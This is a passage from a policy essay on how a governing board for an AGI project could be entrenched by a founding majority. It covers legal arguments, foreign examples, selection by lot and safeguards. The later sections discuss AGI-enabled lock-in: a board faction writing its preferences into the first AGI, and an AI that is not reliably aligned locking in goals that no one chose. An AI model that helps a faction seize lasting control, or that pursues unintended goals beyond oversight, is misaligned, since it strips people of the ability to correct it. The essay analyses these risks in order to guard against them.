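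Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule had defended legislative entrenchment the year before, including entrenchment by simple majority. They argued that the ban on it has no sound basis in the US Constitution's text or history, and that legislatures already bind their successors in other ways, such as by signing long contracts, borrowing money or selling land. Entrenchment can also let a legislature make a promise that people will believe. On this view, a bad entrenched law is a reason to object to that law, rather than to entrenchment in general.

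Rappaport and McGinnis reply that this would in effect let Congress pass constitutional amendments by majority vote. They also cite historical evidence, including early comments by James Madison, that the framers accepted the traditional ban. The disagreement over policy depends on whether the value of letting a legislature make binding promises outweighs the risk that a temporary majority will misuse that power. The risk seems greater for an AGI board, because one party could lock in the overseers of a technology that might keep that party in power. Compensation, which usually lets a government end a bad contract, would not undo several years of unsafe approvals.

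The objection that lawmakers bind their successors anyway is still reasonable. Levinson and Sachs, two American law professors, distinguish formal entrenchment from functional entrenchment, in which a law lasts because it changes the politics around it. An AGI project could create thousands of jobs and large contracts in carefully chosen districts. Legislators who depended on those districts would then defend the board that kept approving the project's work, even if a simple majority could change it. Looking only at voting thresholds would miss this kind of entrenchment.

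Requiring the same majority to adopt rules as to change them also fails when one party can meet the threshold alone. Hungary's constitution formally passed this test, since Fidesz had the two thirds needed for both. Chile's bank law failed it, because no elected legislator voted for the law, yet amending it later took four sevenths. Even so, negotiating the membership of the first board made the law more acceptable to its critics. For an AGI board, who agrees to the first members may therefore matter more than how many votes the rules receive. The constitution could entrench the board's size and selection rules only after two thirds of each chamber, including some members of the largest opposition party, approve the first members. If the founders refused to share the board, the next majority could change it.

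That condition gives the opposition a reason to bargain hard, but the opposition could also refuse every slate in the hope of winning the next election. The board would stay open to packing in the meantime. A deadline after which the rules lock anyway would remove the opposition's leverage, because the founders could wait for the deadline.

### Weakening the advantage of going first

Under delayed entrenchment, the legislature passes the rules now but entrenches them only after the next election, so the sponsors can't be sure whose appointees the lock will protect. The US Constitution similarly delays changes to congressional pay until after the next House election. For an AGI board, the delay would let the current majority add seats before the lock takes effect. It would be safer to lock the number of seats immediately and make the first members provisional, with a full slate chosen after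 the election.

Short first terms would end the founders' majority sooner. If one of seven seats opened every six months, the majority would last two years instead of eight. But if the founders were still in office, they would fill the vacancies too, and a President with four years left could replace the entire board. Vacancy dates should therefore depend on the election calendar. At least four of the seven first terms could end within a year after the next general election, which would give the winner a majority. The founders might win again, but voters would have had a chance to stop them. Short terms would also lower the board's quality, because few experts would leave a career for a six-month post, and members hoping for reappointment would have reason to please whoever grants it.

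A cross-party first slate gives both sides a say without waiting for an election. In the United States, the President would have to nominate the agreed group and the Senate would have to confirm it. If the board regulated private developers, the President could probably dismiss the opposition's members soon after they were confirmed, under *Trump v. Slaughter*. A slate agreed between two parties can also exclude everyone else. If both parties rely on the same AI companies for advice and donations, a board with equal numbers from each may still have a large majority in favour of rapid development.

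Selection by lot stops the founders from choosing individual members, but they may still choose the pool. If 80 per cent of the eligible experts share the founders' outlook, a random draw of seven gives that outlook a majority about 97 per cent of the time. Even with an evenly divided pool, one side gets at least five of the seven seats, enough for a two-thirds vote, about 45 per cent of the time. Drawing three members from each of two party lists and one from a list both parties accept would prevent this. Each party would still control its own list, but not which of its candidates served.

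### Could AGI make the first majority permanent?

Founding majorities have always ended eventually, but *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could change this. Institutions have drifted or collapsed because leaders died, successors had other aims, subordinates rebelled or outsiders conquered them. An institution run by AGI could store an exact description of its goals in many places and use digital error correction to repair any altered copy. It could also keep copies of the original AI systems to consult on new questions and restore if later versions began to drift. It could rely on AI instead of subordinates who might rebel. If it also faced no rival of similar strength, it might pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer.

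Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that, by default, the AGI project's governing board would decide which instructions the first AGI follows, settle unclear cases and approve later changes. If AGI then led quickly to far more capable systems, the project might gain enough power to act as a world government. A faction with a majority on the board at that time could write its own preferences into the system, perhaps with a single vote, without needing to keep its seats for decades.

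Each step is open to dispute. The first AGI project might progress slowly enough for competitors to catch up, and Forethought also notes that other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking components to gain access to the model. Forethought describes its note as a work in progress and its recommendations as weakly held. Even some people who take the longer-term claim seriously have had doubts about it. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a Cold Takes post by a writer who had argued that AI could make this century the most important in history, names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of that case and calls the blog's main treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the technical detail, but it argues mainly that such stability would be feasible, not that anyone would choose it or succeed.

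Another objection is that error correction can preserve the words of a constitution perfectly without settling what they mean in a situation nobody foresaw. The original AI could give its view, but new technologies raise philosophical questions, and an AI that thought them through might change its mind about its goals. An institution could forbid such thinking, but this might also slow its technology and leave it behind any remaining rivals. The argument also assumes that developers can make AI reliably pursue chosen goals, which they can't yet do. If they fail, the AI might lock in goals that no faction on the board wanted.

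None of these objections rules out a lock that lasts for decades, which would still be bad for the people living under it. Forethought argues for an interim agreement on the grounds that people will later understand the problem better and have AI to help them. But a renegotiation date protects the losers only if the first board can't make the outcome irrelevant beforehand. The founding law could therefore forbid the first members from giving the AI any instruction that a later board couldn't reverse, and from changing whose orders the AI obeys without the votes of members chosen by the opposition.
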